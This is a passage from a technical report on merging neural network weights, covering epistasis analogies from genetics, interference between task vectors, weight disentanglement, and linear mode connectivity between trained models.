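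The rule is exact only for quadratic losses and can fail badly for others. In the two-weight network from the start of this report, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the perfect solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a midpoint with a loss of 1. Using the curvature at the midpoint, ⅛dᵀHd is −2, which has the right sign but twice the true size. Using the curvature at either parent, it is +4, which would require the average to have a loss below zero, and that is impossible. Training leaves a model where the loss curves upward in nearly every direction, so measurements made only at the parents can miss a ridge between them.

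### Fisher's geometric model

Genetics has its own model with continuous values. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, contrast Sewall Wright's rugged landscape of genotypes with Ronald Fisher's smooth, single-peaked landscape of traits. In Fisher's model, an organism is a point in a space of traits, each mutation is a step in that space, and fitness falls with distance from an optimum. The steps add up. Epistasis arises because fitness is a curved function of the traits, as *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes* (2022) explains.

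In the simplest version, log fitness is minus the squared distance to the optimum, so the epistasis of two mutations with steps r₁ and r₂ is −2r₁ᵀr₂. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) credits this result to Martin and colleagues. It is AᵀHB with equal curvature in every direction and a minus sign because higher fitness is better. *Why is cancer not more common?* uses a version for tumours in which the optimum moves and a matrix sits between the two vectors, as H does between A and B.

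For steps in random directions, *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with the mutational effects* (2013) shows that the average epistasis is zero. But neither mutations that have survived selection nor task vectors are random steps. In the 2014 analysis, the part of the epistasis that comes from the direction of selection is always negative, because two mutations that both head for the optimum tend to overshoot it. Two fine-tunes for the same task should overshoot in the same way when someone adds them at full strength. (Fisher's model is only a rough guide to the size of these effects. The 2013 analysis found that measured epistasis grows more slowly with the size of the mutations than any version of the model it considered allows.)

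Fisher's model has a counterpart of weight averaging. An animal inherits one copy of each gene from each parent, so if the effects of the two copies add, a first-generation hybrid has traits exactly midway between those of its parents. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* (Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch, 2024) gives a general formula for the expected fitness of hybrids. For the first generation, it reduces to the average log fitness of the parents plus a term m. Because the hybrid's traits are at the midpoint, m must be a quarter of the squared distance between the parents' traits, so the hybrid's log fitness is at least the average of its parents'.

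The gain is large when the parents have drifted from the optimum in unrelated directions. *Coadapted genomes and selection on hybrids* covers the extreme case, in which every difference between the parents is a random step away from the optimum. Each parent has an expected breakdown score of 2, and their first-generation hybrid has a score of 1 because the parents' errors partly cancel.

Real hybrids often do worse. Schneemann and colleagues analyse crosses between sunfish species and find that the hatch rate of hybrid embryos falls rapidly as the parent species become more distantly related. The data suggest a fitness function with a flat top and steep sides, which allows harmful interactions among three or more genes. They recommend the quadratic version as an approximation for small differences in fitness, and the same limit applies to neural networks.

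### The interference functional

The examples so far used one loss for both models. When developers merge models trained for different tasks, each task has its own loss, and they want to know how much worse the merged model is at each task than the model trained for that task. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) derives a formula for this difference.

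Take two task vectors with coefficients λ_A and λ_B. Seen from the specialist at θ₀ + A, the merge is a move of (λ_A − 1)A + λ_B B. If that specialist is at the lowest point of a quadratic loss with curvature H, the merge raises its loss by ½Ω, where

Ω = λ_B² · BᵀHB + 2(λ_A − 1)λ_B · AᵀHB + (λ_A − 1)² · AᵀHA.

Moayedikia calls Ω the interference functional. The first term, overlap, is the loss added on A's task by moving along B in directions where that task is sensitive. The middle term, alignment, contains the epistasis, AᵀHB. When λ_A is below 1, this term lowers the loss if the two vectors affect A's loss in similar ways, because B then makes up for some of the missing part of A. The last term, shrinkage, is the loss added by applying less than all of A.

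With the same H, A and B as before, and both coefficients at 1, only the overlap remains. Then Ω = 2, and the merge adds 1 to the loss on A's task. At one half each, Ω = 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.25, and the merge adds only 0.125. (The epistasis hasn't vanished at full strength. B alone would lower the base model's loss on A's task by 0.5, and the epistasis of 1.5 turns that gain into a loss of 1.)

A and B interfere here even though they are at right angles. Moayedikia proves that when the curvature is uneven, perpendicular task vectors can interfere badly and parallel ones can combine with almost no interference. The interference depends on whether a task vector points in directions where the other task's loss is steeply curved.

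When the loss isn't quadratic, ½Ω leaves out the terms above second order. Moayedikia gives a one-dimensional counterexample with a cubic term. If the loss at a distance s from the specialist is s² − 0.9s³, for instance, moving a distance of 1 raises the loss by only 0.1, but ½Ω gives 1. A bound that adds terms for the cubic part and for imperfect training still holds, but it can be loose.

How much this matters depends on how far the weights move. On a statistical classifier with 15 parameters, where every quantity can be calculated exactly, the median error of ½Ω was 2.9% when the second task vector had a coefficient of 0.1 and 22% when the coefficient was 1.

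Moayedikia then tried the formula on BERT-base, a small language model, merging five pairs of fine-tunes with four methods, at coefficients of 0.5 and 1, using three random seeds, for 240 measurements in all. The exact curvature of such a model is far too large to compute, so Moayedikia instead used the running average of squared slopes that the training program keeps for each weight. If the formula had worked, developers could have screened merges in advance without any test data.

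The formula predicted the damage poorly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.30, where 1 would mean that the formula ranked every merge correctly and 0 that it was no help. The squared length of the move, without curvature, reached 0.39. Even the 0.30 was largely due to full-strength merges doing more damage than half-strength ones. The correlation was 0.16 among half-strength merges and 0.04 among full-strength merges, neither clearly different from zero. In 73 of the 240 cases, the merged model had a lower loss than the specialist, which ½Ω can never predict when the curvature is upward.

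The substitute for the curvature may be too crude, or the quadratic model itself may fail at these distances. Moayedikia could not tell which. Either way, the formula explains how curvature could cause interference but doesn't yet help predict it in a language model.

### Weight disentanglement

A stricter condition looks at what the model outputs rather than at its loss. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call a model weight-disentangled if each task vector changes its output only on inputs from that vector's own task. With f(x; θ) for the output on input x,

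f(x; θ₀ + αA + βB) = f(x; θ₀ + αA) if x belongs to A's task,

and likewise for B. On inputs from neither task, the merged model must behave like the base model.

Disentanglement implies zero epistasis. On A's task, adding B changes nothing whether or not A is present, so the four losses in the definition of ε cancel in pairs. Zero epistasis doesn't imply disentanglement, since B could raise the loss on A's task by the same amount with or without A. Disentanglement also doesn't guarantee good performance, since a merged model that perfectly reproduces a poor specialist is still disentangled.

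Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from this ideal by taking inputs from A's task and counting how often the merged model and the model with A alone give different answers. They do the same for B and add the two rates. This sum, the disentanglement error, was small near the base model in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. It was not small in networks with random weights, so the small error comes from training the base model.

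Linearity can't fully explain why adding task vectors works. If fine-tuning moved the weights so little that the network behaved like a linear function, their contributions would simply add. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this explanation on eight image-recognition tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the smallest CLIP model raised its average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, but applying the same vectors to a linear approximation of the network gave only 57.1%. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start and then merging did better, reaching 76.5%. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) added a curvature penalty to this linear fine-tuning and brought the error close to zero when both tasks had the same coefficient.

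Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, reduce the curvature instead. Adding the other task vectors moves a specialist's weights away from the minimum of its loss, and this raises the loss less where the loss is flat. They fine-tuned CLIP models with a method that steers training toward flat regions of the loss, and the merged models had lower disentanglement error. In the formula for Ω, this amounts to making every entry of H smaller.

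Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that disentanglement describes a good result without explaining its cause. They prove that, where the linear approximation holds, a model is disentangled if different tasks rely on different internal features. They also show that this separation makes the corresponding columns of the model's weight matrices perpendicular, and they find angles close to 90° throughout a CLIP model. These angles are weak evidence, because random high-dimensional vectors are also nearly perpendicular. They also concede that real tasks often share features. Still, a penalty that pushed the columns of each weight update towards right angles improved several merging methods.

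The definition assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common, as with recognising traffic signs and reading handwritten digits. A fine-tune meant to change how a model answers everybody violates this assumption, and disentanglement isn't the right goal for it.

### Non-convex synergy

Epistasis can also be beneficial. A simple formula shows when non-convex synergy, the trouble with the factory that adopts half of a new production system, gets in the way of a merge. Let s be a model's safety and c its capability, each between 0 and 1, and let the model's value be

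v = s × c,

so that a model without either one is worthless. Starting from (0, 0), raising s alone or c alone gains nothing, and raising both gains 1. The epistasis is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is good this time because v measures value rather than loss.

Blending (0, 0) with (1, 1) gives (½, ½), which is worth 0.25, less than the parents' average of 0.5. Blending (1, 0) with (0, 1) gives the same point, but here both parents are worth 0, so the blend is better than either. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two fine-tunes of a base model at (0, 0), adding both changes at full strength gives (1, 1), which is worth 1.

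The surface is a saddle that curves upward along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and downward along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The midpoint rule, applied to value instead of loss, puts the blend 0.25 below the parents' average on the first line and 0.25 above it on the second. Synergy therefore makes the blend worse than the parents' average when one parent has both parts and the other has neither, and better when each parent has the part the other lacks.

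In this example (0, 0) is a poor model. For two good ones, suppose that two components of a system must follow the same convention, and that either convention will do:

v = sc + (1 − s)(1 − c),

where s and c now stand for how far each component has adopted the new convention. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are worth 1, and their blend is worth 0.5. Combining changes at full strength is no help here, because a system that changes only one component is worth 0. The two-weight network has this structure, with the sign of its weights as the convention.

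### Published work on epistasis in neural networks

There seems to be no published measurement of epistasis between task vectors, and no NK model of merged weights. "Non-convex synergy" is not an established term in model merging either. Researchers usually describe merging in terms of the geometry of the loss landscape, and Khan and colleagues organise their survey of the field this way. Much of what epistasis describes can also be described in these terms, since AᵀHB measures curvature.

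Other research on neural networks has also drawn on genetics. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares switching off one attention head, a component of a language model, to a genetic knockout experiment. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) comes closer to epistasis because it switches off several components of small language models together and studies an interaction term for the joint effect. But it removes parts of one network rather than combining two networks.

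*Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures* (2019) uses methods for analysing fitness landscapes to study the low points of a network's loss. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses NK landscapes to check a way of drawing landscapes, but it studies the settings of the training program rather than the weights. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents software that searches for good merging recipes with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of candidates and keep the fittest.

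Epistasis also occurs outside biology. *Epistatic pathways in evolvable mechanical networks* (2024) found strong epistasis in purely mechanical networks, where the effect of a modification depended on which others came before it. It is therefore plausible that neural networks have it too, but this result doesn't show how much.

### Where the analogy breaks

Averaging blends two parents' values, whereas a chromosome passes on each gene whole, and this difference can determine whether a mixture works. Suppose a trait is the sum of the values at two sites and its optimum is 0. One parent has the values (1, −1) and the other has (−1, 1), so both are at the optimum, as is their average, (0, 0). But if a descendant takes each site whole from one parent or the other, half of the possible combinations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which miss the optimum by 2. In Schneemann and colleagues' formula, the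 harm from such shuffling grows with the total change between the parents, even if the changes cancel out within each parent.

Swapping can also do better than averaging. In the s × c example, shuffling the parents (1, 0) and (0, 1) makes a quarter of the offspring (1, 1), which no average of the two can reach. So biological results about recombination don't carry over directly to weight averaging, which is closer to producing a first-generation hybrid.

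Because weights are continuous, developers can also apply half of a task vector. The theorem that links multiple peaks to reciprocal sign epistasis concerns landscapes on which every step is a whole mutation, so it has little bearing on model weights. The K of the NK model, the number of other sites that influence each site, transfers poorly too. In a neural network, nearly every weight influences the effect of nearly every other, so a literal count would put K close to its maximum, where neighbouring points have unrelated fitness. But a small change to a network's weights usually makes only a small change to its loss, and training would be impossible otherwise. Parks and colleagues warn that even in biology, K only roughly summarizes how connected the genes are and doesn't count their molecular partners.

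Epistasis between individual weights depends on the choice of coordinates. If the loss has Hessian H = [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 2]], steps along the two weights interact, but steps along the diagonals u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) don't, because uᵀHv = 0. A genome has natural units, but a network's individual weights aren't singled out in the same way.

Rotating the axes doesn't change the model produced by a plain average or sum. It does affect methods such as TIES that compare task vectors weight by weight. In *Decom-Renorm-Merge*, Chaichana, Trachu and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods rely on the false assumption that a weight in a given position has the same function in every fine-tuned model. They moved the task vectors into a shared set of axes before applying the steps of TIES. With no extra data for tuning, this raised the average accuracy of merged CLIP models from 72.5% to 77.5%.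 On T5-Large, a language model, however, it reached at most 74.5%, below the 80.1% from plain addition of task vectors. In a 2026 post for Oxford Mathematics, Bethan Evans reports a similar dependence on the choice of axes, and notes that the best set takes much more computation to find.

Rescaling the weights nonlinearly changes even a simple average. The two-weight network has perfect solutions at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but their ordinary midpoint has a loss of about 4.1. If we average the logarithms of the weights instead, the midpoint is about (3.16, 0.316). The product of these weights is 1, so the loss is zero. The ordinary average failed because of how we averaged the weights, not because the two solutions conflict.

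Finally, fitness is a single number, whereas a model's safety and capability are measured separately. Each has its own loss and curvature, so the same pair of task vectors can have an epistasis of +1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other. *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (2026), which uses a layered network as a model of how genes produce traits, combines two conflicting objectives into a single fitness score. The formula s × c does the same, and the synergy depends on the choice to multiply. If value were s + c, there would be no epistasis, and every blend would be worth exactly the average of its parents. Both formulas also let a gain in capability offset a loss of safety, which an evaluator with a minimum safety standard would not accept.

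## Linear mode connectivity and the barrier between two trained models

The average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between their weights. Researchers measure the loss of models along the whole line, which requires no training, to find out which models will average well.

### The loss barrier

For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, each proportion α between 0 and 1 gives a mixture, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂. The loss barrier is the highest loss among these mixtures, minus the average loss of the two models:

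B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)).

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. A "mode" here is a well-trained model. In the two-weight network, the barrier between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is 1.

*REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) uses another common formula, which subtracts the weighted average (1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂) instead of the plain average. The choice matters when one model is much better than the other. If two models have losses of 1 and 3 and the loss rises linearly between them, the formula above gives a barrier of 3 − 2 = 1 and the weighted version gives 0. For models of similar quality, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

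The version of the barrier that uses the plain average can't be negative, because the line includes its endpoints. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) points out that it can therefore be positive even when some mixtures are better than both models.

### Curved paths and straight ones

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently reported that separately trained image classifiers are joined by curved paths along which the loss stays low. This surprised many researchers, who had pictured trained networks as occupying isolated regions of low loss. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, describe how Garipov's group searched among simple curves and chains of line segments, while Draxler's group started from the straight line and bent it. Draxler's program places several intermediate models on the line, ties neighbours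 together as if with springs, and moves each model at right angles to the path to lower its loss. Where the loss between two neighbours is still too high, it inserts another model.

In the two-weight network, a curved path can connect two perfect solutions without any loss, even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where every point is perfect. No such path connects (1, 1) to (−1, −1), because each weight has to pass through zero on the way, and the loss there is 1.

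A second hidden unit removes this obstacle. Let the input weights be u₁ and u₂ and the output weights v₁ and v₂, so that the network returns (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x. One perfect solution has u = v = (1, 0), and another has u = v = (−1, 0). Set u = v = (cos t, sin t) and increase t from 0° to 180°. The output is (cos²t + sin²t)x = x for every t, so every network on this half circle is perfect. The straight line between the two solutions still passes through the point where all the weights are zero, so its barrier is still 1.

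Yao and colleagues have since found curved paths of low loss between image generators and between models that match pictures with captions. A curved path doesn't help anyone who wants to average two models, though, because the average lies on the straight line between them. According to Yao and colleagues, straight paths of low loss usually appear either when the models share the early part of their training or when someone has first matched up their internal parts.

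### Copies that split during training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how much training two models must share to end up connected. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random alterations. They then tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the finished copies, and counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points along the line between them.

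With k = 0, the copies begin with identical weights and differ only in the random choices made during training. In every network but the smallest, the error along the line between the finished copies still rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier shrank as k grew, and it vanished once k reached a point early in training.

| Network | Images | Barrier vanishes if the copies split at | Share of training |
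|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which might have explained the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues gave the two copies a full-length training run after the split, whatever the value of k. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the barriers were the same. On ImageNet, the barrier was somewhat higher on the training images than on the test images, and for Inception-v3 it never fully disappeared on the training images at any split they tried.

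These networks are old and small, but the experiment gives a good reason why fine-tunes of one base model so often average well. Their training runs split only after the base model has been fully trained.

### Hidden units in a different order

Networks that share no training don't share an ordering of their hidden units either. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x),

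whose task is to return the size of x without its sign. The weights (1, −1) do this perfectly, with unit 1 handling positive numbers and unit 2 handling negative ones. So do the weights (−1, 1), with the jobs swapped. The average of the two is (0, 0), a network that returns 0 for every input. If we first swap the units of the second network, its weights become (1, −1) as well, and the barrier is gone.

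The same swap works in any layer. If W₁ and b₁ are the weights and offsets that feed a layer, W₂ the weights that read from it, and P a matrix that reorders the units, then replacing

W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁, and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ

leaves the network's function unchanged, because the second reordering undoes the first. Mathematicians call a reordering a permutation, so this property is permutation symmetry. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^55,109 permutations for ResNet-50, against perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

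Researchers in neuroevolution, who breed neural networks by mutation and crossover, encountered this problem decades earlier and called it competing conventions. Crossover takes each unit whole from one parent or the other. A child that gets unit 1 from (1, −1) and unit 2 from (−1, 1) has the weights (1, 1). Both of its units respond to positive inputs and neither responds to negative ones, so it returns 6 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −3. Averaging produces a different faulty network here, but both methods fail because the parents use opposite units for positive and negative inputs.

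### Do all solutions share one basin?

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutations account for practically all the barriers between independently trained networks. Roughly, if the networks have enough units in each layer, then for almost any two solutions that ordinary training finds, some reordering of the units within one network's layers brings the barrier close to zero. The loss landscape would then be a single basin repeated in a huge number of equivalent copies.

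The conjecture is nearly impossible to refute by experiment because there are far too many permutations to try. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a good one therefore proves little. They proposed three ways to search for good permutations efficiently.

One method runs the same images through both networks and pairs the units that respond alike. Another uses no data and searches for the order of units that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Solving this exactly is intractable for networks of more than a few layers, so the algorithm finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing improves, which takes seconds. The method that needs the most computation adjusts the order during a training run to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the best results, though by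 a small margin.

All three removed the barrier for simple networks that classify handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to remove the barrier between two independently trained ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers, but only by making the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

The ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its standard width. Most weights connect the units of one layer to those of the next, so this increases the number of weights about a thousandfold, from 274,000 to roughly 280 million. The experiment supports the conjecture as Entezari and colleagues worded it, for sufficiently wide networks, but provides little evidence about the networks people normally used to sort small images into ten classes.

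Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no permutation can connect. Ordinary training doesn't find these solutions, so they don't contradict the conjecture, but they show that connectivity depends on how networks are trained as well as their architecture.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence is about pairs of networks, which doesn't establish that all networks can be put in one basin. Network A may line up with B under one permutation and with C under a different one, but a shared basin needs one permutation per network that works with all the others at once. The paper also reports that barriers among three networks shrink as width grows, and presents this as the first evidence that the stronger claim might hold under some conditions.

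### Why matched networks can still fail

Even with the units matched, averages of ordinary deep networks performed badly, and Jordan and colleagues found a simple statistical cause. Matched units are similar but not identical. Over many inputs, the responses of two matched units typically have a correlation of about 0.4. If both have variance V, the variance of their average is

(½ + ½ · 0.4) V = 0.7V,

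so the averaged unit varies 30% less from one input to another than its parents do. The calculation is exact only in the first layer. But if every layer lost another 30%, ten layers would leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the original variance. In a 35-layer network, Jordan and colleagues measured a decline to nearly zero. By then the last layers respond almost identically to every input, and the network can't tell one picture from another.

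Their remedy, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit's activations in the averaged network until their mean and spread match those of the parents. For matched ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, this cut the barrier from 76 percentage points to 20. It also worked on networks of normal design that earlier methods had failed to connect. However, a rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between its parents, so REPAIR is better evidence that an averaged network can be repaired than that the loss is flat along that line.

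In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) reported a more awkward result for the matching theory. They averaged very wide networks without matching them. With ResNet-20 at 32 times its standard width, the unmatched average was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the original networks, and the matched average was 5.1 points less accurate. The results varied a lot between the three pairs they tried, so the difference may be chance, but matching clearly wasn't what made the averages work. Randomly shuffling one network's units before averaging also did little harm.

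Ito and colleagues attribute this to the width of the layers. Each trained network uses only a few of the directions available in a wide layer, so two networks can share the same weights with little interference. At layer ℓ, the averaged network then produces roughly (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two original networks' outputs. Its final scores rank the classes much as an ensemble of the two would, but they are far too small, which makes the network underconfident and raises its loss. Multiplying the scores by one suitable constant nearly removes the barrier. The explanation depends on weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards zero during training, and the averages failed when Ito and colleagues weakened it.

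So the barrier between two wide networks may be low because their units do the same jobs and blend, or because their units do separate jobs side by side. We can't tell which from a barrier measurement alone.

### Wider symmetries and larger models

Almost all current language models are transformers, and permuting units isn't enough to align two transformers. A transformer passes along a list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and blocks of ordinary hidden units. The order of the heads is arbitrary, and so is the order of the hidden units, as in simpler networks. But a transformer also has continuous symmetries. For instance, we can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's output, as long as every part that writes to the stream applies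 the rotation and every part that reads from it undoes the rotation.

Each attention head also has infinitely many transformations that change its weights but not its output. A head computes the attention from one word to another by multiplying a "query" from the first by a "key" from the second. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix M, and all the keys by the transposed inverse of M, leaves every such product unchanged. The solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are related in the same way. Two transformers can therefore compute the same function with very different weights, even when their heads and units are in the same order.

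Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, credit Theus and colleagues (2025) with the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity for transformers. Theus and colleagues started by matching the two models by their weights, then trained the transformations that align them to lower the loss of randomly chosen mixtures of the two. Most demonstrations before Li and Shen (2026) used models with at most tens of millions of weights. Li and Shen, in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to models a hundred times larger.

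Li and Shen use more of the symmetries and transform both models instead of holding one fixed. They prove that transforming both adds no new possibilities, because a single transformation of one model can always replace the two transformations. The benefit seems to be that training finds a good solution more easily when both models can be transformed.

The table gives loss barriers for ViT-L, a large image classifier, and two sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. Each Pythia pair has one model trained on a large text collection and another trained on the same collection with duplicates removed.

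| Method | ViT-L | Pythia, 160 million weights | Pythia, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Matching by weights | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching, following Theus and colleagues | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen, one model transformed | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Li and Shen, both transformed | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Matching by weights, which worked so well on wide ResNets, barely helps here and sometimes makes the results worse. Nearly all the improvement comes from learning the transformations.

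Li and Shen describe the barrier of 0.18 as near zero. A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. A barrier of 0.18 multiplies perplexity by e^0.18, or about 1.2. The largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion weights, also had a barrier of 0.18, down from 3.74 before matching. But for OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size from another developer, matching left a barrier of 1.53, which makes perplexity more than four times as high. Size doesn't explain this difference, and Li and Shen suspect the training data, the starting weights or the course of training.

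After matching, ImageNet accuracy along the line between the two ViT-L models starts at 85.8%, falls to 69.4% and climbs back to 83.0%. Without matching, it falls to about 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among a thousand classes. Matching prevents most of the loss, but the merged model is still about 15 percentage points less accurate than the two original models on average, and few people would want to use it.

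The figures for the language models probably make the mixtures look better than they are. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other articles from the same collection. The transformations don't change what the two original models do, but they do change the mixtures, so the mixtures get some training on WikiText that the originals never had. This would explain why, for the Pythia models with a billion weights, adding a tenth of one model to the other lowers perplexity from 17.7 to 13.0, though without matching the same mixture is worse than the original. The barrier could easily be higher on other kinds of text.

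### The shape of the line

Accuracy varies along the line even between well-matched networks. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and matched them in pairs. At 16 times the standard width, a mixture with 90% of one network's weights and 10% of the other's was on average 0.181 percentage points more accurate than the network it was closer to, or about 18 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. Accuracy dropped again towards the middle of the line. The gain was smaller in narrower networks, at 0.118 points for 8 times the standard width and 0.053 for 4 times.

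Moving a tenth of the way towards an unmatched network lowered accuracy by 0.073 points, while moving equally far in a random direction left it unchanged. There is only weak evidence that the mixture gains some of the other network's abilities. Of the 60 or so images that a mixture got right and its nearer parent got wrong, the other parent got 41 right and an unrelated third network got 39 right. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the other parent mainly provides a useful direction to move in, which helps the first network make classifications it was already close to making.

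This shape also shows the limits of the quadratic approximation from the previous section. If the loss were quadratic along the line, the best mixture of two equally good parents would be the midpoint. A gain near each end with a dip between suggests that the loss curves upward close to the trained networks and downward in the middle. Testing only the midpoint will miss the gain near each end.

### Why training stays off the connecting paths

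In practice, a network in training settles near one solution and stays there, even though low-loss paths join many solutions. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) offer an explanation based on curvature and noise in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*.

In a simple example, the loss forms a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper in some places than in others. The loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its centre line, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls at y. The loss is zero everywhere on the centre line, so nothing there pushes the network along the valley. But each training step uses only a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise keeps knocking the network part of the way up the walls. At a given distance from the centre line, the loss is lower where the walls are gentler,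 so the downhill direction points partly towards the gentler part of the valley. On average the network drifts that way, with a force proportional to the noise.

Di Carlo and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real network by building curved low-loss paths between image classifiers with Draxler's method and measuring the curvature along them. The loss stayed nearly constant, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and resumed training, returning them to the path every few steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, and they drifted faster with smaller batches and larger training steps, both of which add noise. On part of the path they even drifted toward higher loss.

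The same group repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment, measuring curvature as well as loss. As they split the copies later in training, the loss barrier between the copies faded first, while a bump in the curvature remained. So two models can count as linearly connected even if the straight line between them crosses a region that ordinary training would tend to leave. Di Carlo and colleagues caution that they examined only the paths their methods find, and that many others exist.

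This matters for merging because averaging gives a model weights that training might never have reached. A given change to the weights does more damage where the curvature is high, so a model from the middle of such a path may tolerate further merging or fine-tuning less well than its parent models, though Di Carlo and colleagues didn't test this.

### Barriers between different strategies

Some barriers remain because the two models really work differently. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of BERT, the small language model mentioned earlier, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed about equally well on the standard tests, but they fell into clusters. Models within a cluster were linearly connected, and barriers separated models in different clusters.

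The clusters differed in how their models handled unusual sentences. Models in one cluster behaved as if they were mostly comparing lists of words. Such a model is likely to conclude that "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer", since the two sentences contain the same words. Models in another cluster relied more on syntax. Ordinary test sentences rarely distinguish these strategies, so the models' losses were similar. Because every copy started from the same trained base model, differences in the order of their hidden units are unlikely to explain the barriers.

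Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually average well, but averaging can fail when fine-tuning leads them to use the same parts differently.

Lubana and colleagues linked barriers to strategies more generally. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to an input leave both models' answers unaffected. For example, an image classifier that recognises fish by their shape will ignore a change of background, while one that relies on blue water won't. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) summarises their result that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if they can't be linearly connected. We have to apply this after matching, since a network and a reordered copy of itself work identically but can still have a large barrier between them.

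Different training methods can also lead to different kinds of solution. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW and Muon, two popular rules for updating a model's weights based on the slope of the loss. They constructed a small network for which both rules reach zero loss, but in separate regions, so every path between the two solutions, curved or straight, crosses higher loss. In the larger language model GPT-2, however, they found curved low-loss paths between versions trained with each rule, although straight-line mixing met a large barrier. Along the curved paths, the weight matrices changed gradually from the pattern typical of one rule to the pattern typical of the other.

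### What a low barrier leaves open

It is tempting to turn the result of Lubana and colleagues around and conclude that two models with no barrier between them must work the same way. This doesn't follow. Consider a network that returns

f(x) = max(0, x) + v · max(0, −x).

With v = 1, the model returns the absolute value of x, and with v = −1, it returns x itself. If the test set contains only positive numbers, both models answer correctly, as does every mixture of them, so the loss is always zero and so is the barrier. But given −3, one model returns 3, the other returns −3, and their average returns 0, which neither original model does. The barrier can reveal a difference between two models only if the test set includes inputs that expose it.

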